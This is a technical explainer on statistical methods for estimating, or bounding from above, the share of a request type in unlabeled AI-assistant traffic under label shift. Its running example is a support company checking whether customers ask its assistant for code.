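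Labeled examples can correct the probabilities. Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of all classes with a single number. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a separate adjustment for each class, and vector scaling also rescales each class separately. The confusion matrix can also serve as a crude calibrator, as in the company's example. Garg and colleagues show that maximum likelihood with this calibration performs much like inversion. They conclude that EM's usual advantage comes from the finer information in the probabilities, not from the likelihood. EM therefore has little advantage over inversion if a language model returns only a class name.

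Calibration doesn't ensure that an absent class gets an estimated share of zero. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) reports that in two groups of breast cancer patients, EM estimated shares of 7.5 and 7.2 percent for a subtype that neither group contained.

Zhang's 2026 incremental prior update first counts only the messages on which the classifier is most confident. The fraction of messages it counts at this stage equals the lowest recall of any class, which is 88 percent in the example. It then goes through the remaining messages from most to least confident, adjusts each one's class probabilities using the class shares counted so far, and counts it under its most probable class. A final pass over all the messages gives the estimate.

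This method can estimate a class's share as exactly zero. If none of the confident messages count as code, the adjustment multiplies every later probability of code by zero, so code is never counted. That would be correct if the traffic contained no code requests, but it could also happen if customers sent only a few, worded so oddly that the classifier was unsure about all of them. A reference set built from benchmark problems would make this error more likely. Conversely, a few confident false positives would be enough to give an absent class a positive share.

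### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible shares, and updates it with the data. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) applies this to the confusion-matrix approach. In its model, the true shares and error rates determine how likely each set of answers is, both in the reference set and in live traffic. The result is a range of plausible, non-negative shares that reflects uncertainty in both the error rates and the traffic.

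No share can be exactly zero either. Ziegler and Czyż assume that every class has some chance of occurring, and they suggest Dirichlet distributions as priors. A Dirichlet distribution spreads probability continuously over the possible shares, so any single value, including zero, has a probability of zero, however much traffic the company observes. The company can still estimate the probability that the share is below its tolerance, which is usually more practical.

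A flat prior, which treats all combinations of shares as equally likely, puts little probability on very small shares. With three classes, it gives a 0.2 percent probability that code's share is below one in a thousand. With O*NET's 41 general activities, the probability that any one activity's share is that small is still only about 4 percent. A company that expects most capabilities on a long list to go unused should choose a prior that favors small shares.

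The choice also affects the estimate itself. Suppose the company knows its error rates exactly and sees 200 flags in 10,000 messages. With a flat prior, the average of the plausible shares is about 0.13 percent, or 13 requests, because chance errors could hide a few code requests and there are no negative shares to offset that possibility in the average. Ziegler and Czyż also tested a slightly stronger Dirichlet prior, with all its parameters set to 2, and reported the single most probable set of shares. That prior gives almost no weight to shares right next to zero. In the company's case, the most probable share would be about 16 requests, but neither figure is evidence of real code requests.

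*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) distinguishes the share in the underlying population from the share in the particular sample, and its Precise Quantifier estimates both. For the support company, the first describes customers' general habits and the second describes the requests in one month's log. Under the method's default prior, the population share can't be exactly zero, but the log can contain exactly zero code requests, and the method can give a probability for that. With 200 flags, error rates known exactly and a flat prior, that probability is only about 5 percent, because one, two or ten code requests would fit the data almost as well as none.

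For long lists of classes, *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) links similar classes in a network and assumes that linked classes have similar shares and patterns of error. This makes estimates for rare classes less noisy, because they also draw on data from linked classes. The formula that converts the model's scores into shares always gives positive values, so the estimate for an absent class is never exactly zero. The links can also inflate that estimate. If the support company linked "spreadsheet formulas" to "scripts" and customers often asked for formulas, the method would tend to raise its estimate for scripts, which might be the class the company wanted to rule out.

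### How accurate the estimators are

Researchers have mostly compared these estimators on images, short texts and tables of data, by taking labeled data, changing the class shares artificially and hiding the labels. Zhang used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the most extreme setting, a few classes dominated each test set and several had few members or none. With 2,500 labeled images for calibration, the mean squared errors in the ratios of live to reference shares, in thousandths, were:

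| Estimator | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 50.1 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Regularized inversion | 5.27 | 5.03 | 4.66 | 4.07 |
| EM | 14.06 | 9.53 | 3.16 | 0.89 |
| Incremental prior update | 12.62 | 7.57 | 2.07 | 0.78 |

Every correction was far better than counting. Without calibration, regularized inversion had less than half the error of EM, but with vector scaling, EM had less than a quarter of the error of regularized inversion. This fits Garg and colleagues' finding that maximum likelihood can have between a half and a tenth of the squared error of inversion. Calibration mattered much more than the choice between EM and the newer incremental update.

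For ten equally common reference classes, the best result corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points in a class's share, compared with 2.2 points for counting. A company that tolerates one in a thousand needs an error well below 0.1 points. These figures are averages over all ten classes. The error for an absent class could be smaller, but the table gives no evidence that it is. Language models may also be more accurate on customer requests than Zhang's classifier was on photographs, which would help every method.

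*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison, using 42 datasets with 2 to 100 classes. The paper's method records how the classifier's probabilities are distributed within each class of the reference set, then finds the mixture of these distributions that best matches the new data. An older version measured ordinary distances between sets of probabilities, but this one compares ratios of probabilities because the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent can matter more than the difference between 50 and 51 percent. Ratios become unstable when a probability is close to zero, so the method first moves all the probabilities slightly closer to equal.

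When six methods were ranked by absolute error from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), the new method had an average rank of 1.9, the older version 2.2, EM 2.5, inversion 4.1 and counting 4.6. Averaging the classifier's probabilities came last at 5.7. The first round of EM also did worse than counting in the company's example. On text, the new and older versions tied at 1.9 and EM was close behind at 2.3, so the more elaborate geometry may add little for a request log.

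Moreo and colleagues also found that cases in which many shares were close to zero were harder. Their method did better than the older version in these cases. The Bayesian estimators benefited from a prior that favored small shares, but the researchers chose that prior to suit the test. A company can do the same only if it already has reason to think that most of its classes are rare, and its conclusion will then depend partly on that belief.

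Kimura's results are the most relevant to long lists. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the errors in the estimated shares added up to 0.22 with the graph-based method, 0.92 with regularized inversion and 1.62 with plain inversion. The total cannot exceed 2 if the shares are valid, so plain inversion was close to useless. But the table gives EM a total of 2.10, which is above that limit. It also lists EM and maximum likelihood as separate methods with very different errors, although EM is a way of computing maximum likelihood, so the comparisons with these two methods are unreliable. The graph-based method's average error of 0.22 percentage points per class was also larger than the smallest true share in the test, about 0.15 percent, so it could estimate the overall pattern well and still be unable to tell the rarest class from an absent one.

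For a single yes-or-no question, the Precise Quantifier gave narrower ranges than competing methods in most tests with a reasonably strong classifier, and its ranges still contained the true share often enough. EM's single best estimate often had lower error. Igiraneza and colleagues sort the classifier's scores into eight groups with equal numbers of labeled examples, so a systematic bias in the scores has little effect. That would suit a language model whose stated confidence is poorly calibrated but still higher for real code requests than for others.

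### Which estimator to use

Plain inversion is a good choice when there are a few large classes and the classifier returns only a predicted class, as in the support company's case. It's easy to check by hand, and its estimates for an absent class fall on both sides of zero instead of always being positive. If the classifier also returns probabilities and the company has enough labeled requests to calibrate them, EM or the method of Moreo and colleagues should estimate the common classes more accurately.

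Traffic shares are harder for every method to estimate when there are many small classes. Schumacher and colleagues compared 24 methods on 40 datasets and found clearly larger errors with several classes than with two. Methods that handle all the classes together, including EM, did best. Estimating each class separately against the rest and then combining the results did worse, even with the methods that did best in the two-class tests. Igiraneza and colleagues cite evidence that this approach can violate the label-shift assumption, because the mix of "other" requests may change.

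For a long list of classes, a usable overall estimate probably requires smoothing or a suitable prior, but both give every class a positive share. A company could use such a method to identify classes that might be absent, then check each one separately. For each check, it would set a strict threshold, measure the false positive rate for each common kind of request, and estimate the share by inversion, leaving any negative results unchanged. None of the comparisons above tested this combination, so the company should first try it on labeled requests from which it has removed a class.

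## When unlabeled traffic can determine that a share is zero

Chance errors shrink as traffic grows, but some uncertainty would remain however much traffic the support company logged. To isolate that uncertainty, suppose the company has unlimited traffic and an unlimited reference set, so it knows every flag rate and error rate exactly. Statisticians call a share identifiable if only one value would then fit the data.

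Whether the company can identify code's share depends largely on what it assumes about the non-code requests. If it has a complete list of classes and examples of each, it can usually work out every share. If the list may be incomplete, it can't show from traffic alone that a share is positive, but it can sometimes show that a share is zero.

### With a complete list of classes

Matrix inversion gives a single, correct answer when label shift holds, the list covers every kind of request in the traffic, the reference set includes every class on the list, and the distributions of the classes are linearly independent. Linear independence means that no mixture of some of the classes looks exactly like a mixture of the others. In their 2020 work on maximum likelihood, Garg and colleagues prove that linear independence guarantees a unique answer, and that without it, in some cases, two different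 sets of shares fit the same traffic. If the classifier returns only a class name, linear independence amounts to the confusion matrix having an inverse.

With two or three classes, linear independence means only that no class is a mixture of the others, but with four or more it requires more. Suppose the classes are writing Python, fixing Python, writing SQL (a database language) and fixing SQL, and a crude classifier picks out one word from each request at random, either the action or the language. A month of requests split evenly between writing Python and fixing SQL would produce "write", "fix", "Python" and "SQL" a quarter of the time each, and so would a month split evenly between writing SQL and fixing Python. The company couldn't tell which two classes were absent, even though no class is a mixture of the other three.

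A more common problem is that the classifier can barely tell two classes apart. Suppose the support company splits code into writing code and fixing code. The classifier labels 46 percent of requests to write code as "writing" and 44 percent as "fixing", and does the reverse for requests to fix code. It also gives each of these labels to 1 percent of all other requests. If 5 percent of live requests are to fix code and none are to write it, the company will see 315 "writing" labels and 325 "fixing" labels in a month of 10,000 requests. The matrix has an inverse, and applying it correctly gives shares of 0 percent for writing and 5 percent for fixing.

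But if five of those messages had been labeled "writing" instead of "fixing", inversion would have given 2.5 percent for each class. If ten had, it would have given 5 percent for writing code and zero for fixing it, the reverse of the true split. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 25 messages, so the split estimated from an ordinary month is close to meaningless. Unlimited traffic would remove that noise, but the estimate would still be sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. If live requests to fix code received each label 45 percent of the time, instead of 44 and 46 percent, the company would estimate 2.5 percent for each class however much traffic it collected.

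Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, measures this weakness as the smallest distance between any mixture of some classes and any mixture of the rest. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of requests. As seen through this classifier, writing code and fixing code are only 0.02 apart. Lecestre proves that two different sets of shares must produce traffic that differs by at least an amount proportional to the smallest distance. When that distance is close to zero, very different shares can produce almost the same log.

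The combined share of the two classes is still well determined, at 5 percent. Because shares can't be negative, a combined share of zero means both classes are absent, even if the classifier can't distinguish them at all and the matrix has no inverse. The company can therefore merge near-identical classes, test whether their combined share is zero, and separate them only if it is positive. It could also use the classifier's probabilities, which Lipton and colleagues suggest when the matrix built from one-word answers has no inverse.

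### When the list is incomplete

Suppose that 5 percent of live traffic consists of requests for spreadsheet formulas, which the company forgot to list, and that the classifier labels 40 percent of them as code. The other 95 percent is the usual mix of product questions and summaries, with no code. The flag rate is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9 percent, and inversion gives an estimated code share of (3.9 − 2) / 0.88, or about 2.2 percent. The company would report 216 requests for code a month when there were none, and more traffic would make it more confident in this wrong estimate.

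An unlisted class can also hide real code requests. If the classifier never labeled formula requests as code, it would produce fewer false flags than the company expected, and 11 real code requests a month would be just enough to make up the difference. The company would estimate a share of zero, although the true share would be slightly above a tolerance of one in a thousand.

Lecestre proves that maximum likelihood is fairly robust to this problem. The error bound depends on how much of the traffic is unlisted, but not on what that traffic looks like. This is reassuring for estimates of common classes' shares, but it doesn't help much in showing that a class is absent, because 5 percent unlisted traffic is fifty times a tolerance of 0.1 percent.

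*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies this situation. Under open-set label shift, examples within each listed class have the same distribution in the reference set and in live traffic, but the traffic may also contain a new class whose distribution is unknown. The new class can represent everything missing from the list.

Without further assumptions, the shares are not identifiable. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why by multiplying every listed share by the same fraction and moving the removed requests to the unlisted class. For example, traffic that is 70 percent product questions and 30 percent summaries could equally be 35 percent product questions, 15 percent summaries and 50 percent something unlisted that looks like a seven-to-three mixture of the two. This construction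 never changes a share of zero. A zero share for code is uncertain because some requests the company attributes to other classes may really be for code.

Garg and colleagues give three conditions on how the unlisted class may overlap with the listed ones:

- Weak positivity requires a set of possible requests that the unlisted class never produces, and within which the listed classes are linearly independent. If every class has a positive share, the shares are identifiable only if this holds. It isn't sufficient, because two different sets of requests can both meet the condition and lead to different shares, and the company wouldn't know which set was really free of unlisted requests.
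- Strong positivity requires that each listed class has some requests that no other class produces, listed or unlisted. For code, these might be messages that ask for a Python script by name. This is sufficient.
- Separability requires that the unlisted class never produces a request that a listed class could produce, and that the listed classes are linearly independent. This is also sufficient, but it fails in the example. "Can you make my invoice sheet add up by month?" could be a request for a formula or for a script.

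Liu and colleagues object that conditions of this kind are hard to enforce in practice and that many common distributions, including the normal distribution, violate them. They allow the classes to overlap and instead assume a relationship between their distributions:

f_k(x) = f_0(x) × exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

Here f_0 is the distribution of one listed class, such as product questions, and can have any shape. φ(x) is a list of features of the request, such as its embedding, and α_k and β_k are numbers to estimate for each other class, including the unlisted one. In this formula, the logarithm of the ratio between any two classes' distributions is a weighted sum of the features. Under this assumption and some milder ones, Liu and colleagues prove that all the shares are identifiable, and they derive what they believe are the first valid confidence intervals for shares under open-set label shift.

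For a support assistant, the assumption is strongest for unlisted traffic, which the company knows least about. The formula has to describe the unlisted class as a whole, but that class is likely to contain many different kinds of requests. Requests for formulas and requests for jokes might each fit the formula, but a mixture of the two generally wouldn't. The proof also requires the unlisted class to have a positive share, so it doesn't cover a company whose list is complete.

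### The range of possible shares

The company may not need the other shares at all. If it only wants to know about code, it can treat everything else as a single unknown:

F = πH + (1 − π)G

F is the distribution of live traffic, H is the distribution of code requests, and G is the distribution of all other requests, whether or not they are on the list. π is the share of live traffic that is code requests. The company knows F from its log and H from its reference set, but knows nothing about G. Estimating π from F and H is called mixture proportion estimation.

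In general, several values of π fit. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows an example in which the true proportion is 0.5 but 0.7 fits equally well. If one value fits, every smaller value fits too, because the company can always move some of the code requests into G and treat them as other requests that look like code. If it moves all of them, then G = F and π = 0. So without some assumption about G, the company can never prove from the traffic that anybody asks for code. Even a month full of messages saying "write me a Python script" would be compatible with a share of zero, if some other kind of request happened to be worded that way.

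This is absurd for Python scripts, but not for every application. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a detector looking for gamma rays from a radioactive source such as cesium-137. Background radiation covers all the energies the source emits, as well as others, so any reading could have come from the background.

There is, however, a largest value of π that fits, which can be written κ*. It depends only on F and H, so unlimited data would determine it exactly. The possible shares are then all the values from zero to κ*. Zhu and colleagues relate κ* to the true share as follows:

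κ* = π + (1 − π) × κ(G|H)

The last term, κ(G|H), is the largest fraction of the other traffic that could pass for a random sample of code requests. If it is zero, G is called irreducible with respect to H, and κ* equals the true share. Most methods of mixture proportion estimation assume irreducibility and report κ* as the share, so they overestimate the share when the assumption fails.

Nobody can check irreducibility directly, because there is no sample of G. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) studies a version of the problem in which neither class is available in pure form. It proves that the data always have exactly one explanation in which the classes are irreducible with respect to each other, so such an explanation exists even when it is not the true one.

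An absent class is the exception. Neither term in the formula for κ* can be negative, so if κ* is zero, both terms are zero. The company would then know that nobody asks for code. It would also know, without having to assume it, that the rest of the traffic is irreducible.

### An upper limit on the share

The company can find an upper limit on π without estimating any distributions. Take any set A of possible requests that includes at least some code requests, and write F(A) for the fraction of live traffic that falls in A and H(A) for the fraction of code requests that do. Then

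F(A) = πH(A) + (1 − π)G(A) ≥ πH(A)

and so π ≤ F(A) / H(A).

The inequality holds because (1 − π)G(A) can't be negative. If A is the set of requests that the classifier flags as code, F(A) is the flag rate and H(A) is the recall, which gives

share ≤ flag rate / recall

This ceiling doesn't depend on the false positive rate, how many other classes there are, whether they are on the list, or whether they have changed since the company built its reference set. With 3.9 percent of traffic flagged because of the unlisted formula requests, the ceiling is 3.9 / 0.90 = 4.3 percent. The true share is zero, so this limit is loose but correct, whereas the 2.2 percent from inversion is wrong.

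In a month with only product questions and summaries, the ordinary threshold gives a ceiling of 2 / 0.90 = 2.2 percent. The stricter threshold from the earlier example, with a recall of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, gives a ceiling of 0.1 / 0.60 = 0.17 percent, or 17 requests a month. The company can try any set of requests it likes. Suppose that code requests come in three kinds of wording:

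| Wording | Fraction of code requests | Fraction of live traffic | Ceiling on code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a programming language | 50% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Asks for a script without naming a language | 40% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Asks to export data | 10% | 1.4% | 14% |

All three ceilings are valid, so the lowest one applies, and code makes up at most 0.1 percent of traffic. The company doesn't have to explain the 140 messages a month about exporting data, because half of any requests for code would name a programming language, and only five messages a month do.

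If no live message ever named a programming language, the ceiling would be zero. More generally, κ* is the lowest ceiling that any set of requests can give, a result that Zhu and colleagues credit to Blanchard and others. κ* is zero if some kind of request makes up a positive fraction of code requests but never occurs in the traffic. The classes can still overlap heavily, as long as some code requests are unmistakable. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, argue that most real classes have such examples, such as handwritten digits too clear to be mistaken for any other digit.

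κ* can also be zero when every kind of code request does occur in the traffic. Sanderson and Scott give the case of two bell curves with different averages. Suppose the classifier's scores for code requests follow one curve and its scores for everything else follow the other, and the code curve is at least as wide. As the company moves further out along the code side, other requests become rarer and rarer relative to code requests, so the ceiling falls toward zero without ever reaching it. With unlimited data this would be enough to establish absence. In practice the lowest ceilings would come from wordings so unusual that the company might never collect enough examples of them.

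If code is absent but κ* is positive, unlabeled traffic can't determine that code's share is zero. Suppose one in a thousand live messages comes from developers who paste in code and ask why it doesn't work with the company's product, and these messages are worded just like code requests of every kind. The ceiling on code's share could never fall below 0.1 percent, however much traffic arrived. A company with a tolerance of 0.2 percent could still treat code as unused.

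*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turns the ceiling into an estimator called Best Bin Estimation. It divides the flag rate by the recall at every possible threshold and chooses the threshold where this ratio, plus an allowance for sampling error, is lowest. With unlimited data, the estimate is exact if some members of the class but no non-members score above one of the thresholds. Otherwise it is too high by up to the false positive rate divided by the recall. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the same method. An estimate of zero from such software is not always evidence that the class is absent. Garg and colleagues report that the developer of an earlier method conceded that it often failed and returned zero.

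The ceiling is less useful for measuring an unlisted class. Garg and colleagues (2022) tried calculating a ceiling for each listed class and assuming the remainder was unlisted. The errors accumulated, and the method greatly underestimated the unlisted share, as one would expect if each ceiling is somewhat too high.

### What the ceiling still assumes

The ceiling depends on the recall, so it holds only if real code requests resemble the ones in the reference set. Work on learning from positive and unlabeled data usually makes a strong form of this assumption, that every member of the class was equally likely to be labeled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) calls this "selected completely at random".

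They also describe a common way it can fail, in which members that resemble non-members are less likely to be labeled. For example, a disease with few symptoms is harder to diagnose. Similarly, a reference set of code requests may contain too many obvious ones, and the company would then overestimate its recall and set the ceiling too low. If the strict threshold caught only 20 percent of real code requests instead of 60 percent, the correct ceiling would be 50 requests a month instead of 17.

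Still, this assumes much less than full label shift does. Only the recall for code has to carry over to live traffic. If real recall is higher than the company thinks, the ceiling still holds but is looser than it could be. To establish that the share is positive, the company also has to know how often other requests look like code.

Labels on the flagged messages can lower the ceiling further. If a fraction s of the live messages in A are requests for code, then the share equals s × F(A) / H(A), a special case of a theorem by Zhu and colleagues. At the strict threshold, the classifier flags about ten messages a month. If the company knew that no more than one in ten of these was for code, the ceiling would fall from 17 requests a month to fewer than two. If none of them ever was, the share would be zero. Labeling works even when irreducibility fails, since a person may recognize from context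 that a message isn't a request for code when the classifier can't.

Some methods can also estimate a positive share without irreducibility. Yao and colleagues move a small part of the traffic into the known class, chosen so that irreducibility holds for the new pair of classes. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In their example, the estimate falls from 0.7 to within 0.01 of the true 0.5.

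*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two features of an item are unrelated within a class. If the company had examples of code requests, it would need two features that are unrelated among all its other requests. It would then look for the share of code that, once subtracted from the traffic, left the features unrelated. The paper also provides a test of this assumption that uses only unlabeled data, which irreducibility lacks. But the other requests are a mixture, and mixtures tend to create relationships between features. Summary requests are long and full of legal terms, while product questions are short and have few, so length and legal vocabulary would be related across the mixture even if they were unrelated within each type of request. A second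 version of the method allows for this by requiring the features to be unrelated only after accounting for a third.

### Why traffic cannot confirm label shift

All of these results assume that code requests in live traffic have the same distribution as in the reference set, and in general the company can't check this with unlabeled traffic. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They construct two worlds with the same reference set and the same live inputs. A class is assigned in the same way in both worlds in one region of inputs, but in another region it is assigned in only one of them. Any method that doesn't use live labels will behave identically in both worlds, so more unlabeled data won't help. Their theorem concerns classifiers that return several plausible labels at once,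 but the construction causes the same problem for estimating shares.

For example, the 140 messages about exporting data could all be product questions, as label shift implies, or could include about 117 requests for code, as covariate shift implies. Suppose that no message in the log names a programming language and that, in the covariate shift case, every code request is worded like these messages. The ceiling on the share of code requests would then be zero in both cases, but it would be wrong under covariate shift because live code requests would no longer resemble those in the reference set.

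*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) states that, under conditions similar to those here, the two assumptions cannot be distinguished from the data alone. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) likewise concludes that neither can be verified without labels from the new setting. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) concludes that every method of estimating a classifier's accuracy from unlabeled data relies on some assumption about the shift and may be useless under a different one.

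Traffic is sometimes inconsistent with label shift, as when inversion gives a share far below zero. But a log that passes such a test may still have come from the second world. Labels on live requests provide a better check. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes how to use labels that arrive one at a time to check whether a correction specified in advance fits new data.

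If a class is absent from live traffic, the company can't measure how well the classifier recognizes live requests from that class, even with labels, because there are no such requests to label. It can only look for code requests the classifier missed, so it should label a sample of the messages the classifier didn't flag as well as those it did.

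## How much traffic and labeling a finding of "unused" requires

With unlimited data, the flag rate divided by the recall is an upper bound on code's share. A company counts flags in a limited log and measures recall on a limited reference set, so its upper bound must allow for sampling error in both.

### When the classifier flags nothing

Suppose the classifier flags none of n requests. If its long-run flag rate on such traffic is p, the probability of seeing no flags is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So the company can be 95 percent confident that the flag rate is at most 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Here, 95 percent confidence means that a company using this method repeatedly would set its limit too low at most one time in twenty.

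A classifier that catches only some code requests gives a weaker limit:

share ≤ 3 / (n × recall)

If the classifier does flag something, a larger number replaces the 3. For 10,000 requests and a recall of 60 percent, the ceilings are:

| Flags | Number that replaces 3 | Ceiling on code's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.10% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.18% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 0.28% |

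The company's strict threshold, which has a recall of 60 percent, flags about ten messages in a month without code. The ceiling is therefore 0.28 percent, compared with 0.17 percent if the company had unlimited data. To reach 0.05 percent, the company could have somebody read the ten flagged messages, which takes about five minutes and is easier than finding a classifier with equal recall and almost no false positives. If none of the messages is for code, the number of confirmed flags is zero and the first row of the table applies.

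The same formula gives the amount of traffic needed. At 60 percent recall, a ceiling of 0.1 percent requires 5,000 requests with no confirmed flag, and a ceiling of 0.01 percent requires 50,000, or five months of traffic. If nobody read the flagged messages, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about one in 72,000 to have an even chance of flagging nothing in those five months. A reader would have to check about 50 flagged messages.

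The company has to choose its threshold before it looks at the traffic it will count. It can use an earlier month's traffic to make that choice. Suppose it instead calculates a separate 95 percent ceiling for each of three kinds of wording, such as messages that name a programming language, and keeps the lowest. Each ceiling has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 14 percent, and the lowest is the most likely to be wrong. The company should also measure recall on code requests it didn't use to choose the threshold, because a threshold that looks best on one set of examples usually does a little worse on others.

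Recall is also an estimate. If the classifier flags 300 of 500 labeled code requests, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 56 percent. To keep the overall chance of error at 5 percent, the company can allow 2.5 percent each for recall and the flag count, which raises the numerator of the ceiling from 3 to 3.7. The ceiling then rises from 0.05 to 0.07 percent. With only 20 labeled code requests, 12 of them flagged, recall could be as low as 36 percent and the ceiling would be 0.10 percent.

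### A detector that never reports anything

If the company hasn't measured recall at all, a month without flags sets no upper limit on how often the traffic uses the capability. For example, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of simulated conversations, human readers found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them, a recall of 22 percent. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

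Someone who assumed the check had 90 percent recall would have concluded from those 100 conversations that at most 3.3 percent were defective. Zhang and colleagues instead apply the rule of three to the recall. Catching none of 23 defects implies a recall of at most 13 percent. Because the recall could be zero, the bound on the defect rate, 3 / (n × recall), has no upper limit. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help either, because with no flags its estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

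The language model behind the check had recorded many of the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the model scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no better category. The scores did not affect the final pass-or-fail verdict, which depended only on whether the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

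The simulated customers were designed to be difficult, so recall might be higher with real ones. But a similar fault could easily affect the support company. Its classifier might recognize a request for code while the program that builds the monthly report files it under "other". The company should measure recall on the whole system by feeding in known code requests and counting how many appear as code requests in the report.

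### Why subtracting false positives needs so many labels

The company might prefer to use its ordinary threshold and subtract the expected false positives. If the false positive rate is exactly 2 percent, a month with 200 flags gives an estimate of zero, and the company can be 95 percent confident that the share is below 0.26 percent.

The company doesn't know the false positive rate exactly, though. If it measured the rate on 1,000 labeled non-code requests, of which the classifier flagged 20, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, three times as large as the 0.14 points from the traffic. With both included, the limit rises to 0.87 percent. Ten times as much traffic lowers it only to 0.83 percent, and further traffic makes almost no difference. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the company would need about 68,000 labeled non-code requests, even with unlimited traffic.

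Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the general formula for the variance of a corrected estimate:

[Var(flag rate) + share² × Var(recall) + (1 − share)² × Var(false positive rate)] / (recall − false positive rate)²

When the share is zero, the recall term disappears and the uncertainty in the false positive rate counts in full. A company that plans to subtract should therefore spend its labeling budget on non-code requests, and one that plans to use the ceiling should spend it on code requests.

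Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest use a language model to label a sample of content and estimate each day what fraction of views went to content that breaks a given policy. If the true rate is 0.1 percent and the model has 90 percent recall, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the detections false and the measured rate 1.9 times the true one. Pinterest therefore tunes the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

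Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and, as a rule of thumb, corrects it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. When a class is absent, every detection is a false positive, so the two rates are equal and the correction is always necessary.

The limit also depends on the formula's denominator, which is recall minus false positive rate. Fiedler (2026) calls this difference J in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and uses it to judge whether a corrected estimate is trustworthy. J is 0.88 for the company's classifier. If it were 0.44 and the other uncertainties stayed the same, the limit would be twice as high.

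Fiedler also warns against reusing error rates measured in another setting. In a test on biology questions, one model graded two others, and J was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. The support company would take a similar risk if it kept last year's error rates after launching a new product. If the false positive rate had risen by half a percentage point, the company would overestimate code's share by 0.57 percentage points, and collecting more traffic wouldn't reveal the mistake.

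The labeled requests should also be a random sample of the traffic they represent. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer for detecting unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6 percent to 33.3 percent across prompt wordings, but these rates rest on small counts and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Crayton also used 48 labeled answers per prompt to correct a comparison between two prompts, and estimated a difference of 3 percentage points, with an interval from −15 to +20.

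### Limits for all the classes together

The calculation above treats all non-code requests as one group. For several classes, Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, propose a method called MaC-LP, for "matrix constraints linear programming". It finds a range for every class's share without inverting the confusion matrix, and the ranges are valid for small samples as long as label shift holds. The method has four steps:

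1. Run the classifier on the reference set and on live traffic, and count its answers. With K classes, this gives K² entries in the confusion matrix and K answer frequencies in live traffic.
2. Calculate an exact confidence interval for each of these K² + K numbers. To keep the total chance of error at 5 percent, each interval gets 5 percent divided by K² + K.
3. Keep every set of non-negative ratios w (live share divided by reference share) that could have produced the live answers, given these intervals.
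4. For each class, find the smallest and largest ratio in what remains, using linear programming, a standard way of optimizing under linear constraints. Multiplying by the reference share turns the ratios into shares.

The third step comes down to two inequalities for each answer i:

Σ_j C_high(i,j) × w_j ≥ q_low(i)

Σ_j C_low(i,j) × w_j ≤ q_high(i)

C(i,j) is the fraction of the reference set that belongs to class j and receives answer i, and q(i) is the fraction of live requests that receive answer i. "Low" and "high" are the ends of the intervals. Li and colleagues prove that these inequalities keep exactly the ratios that some combination of values inside the intervals could explain, so no method could give a smaller region from the same intervals alone. Also requiring the fractions to add up to one can shrink the region, but the problem is then no longer linear.

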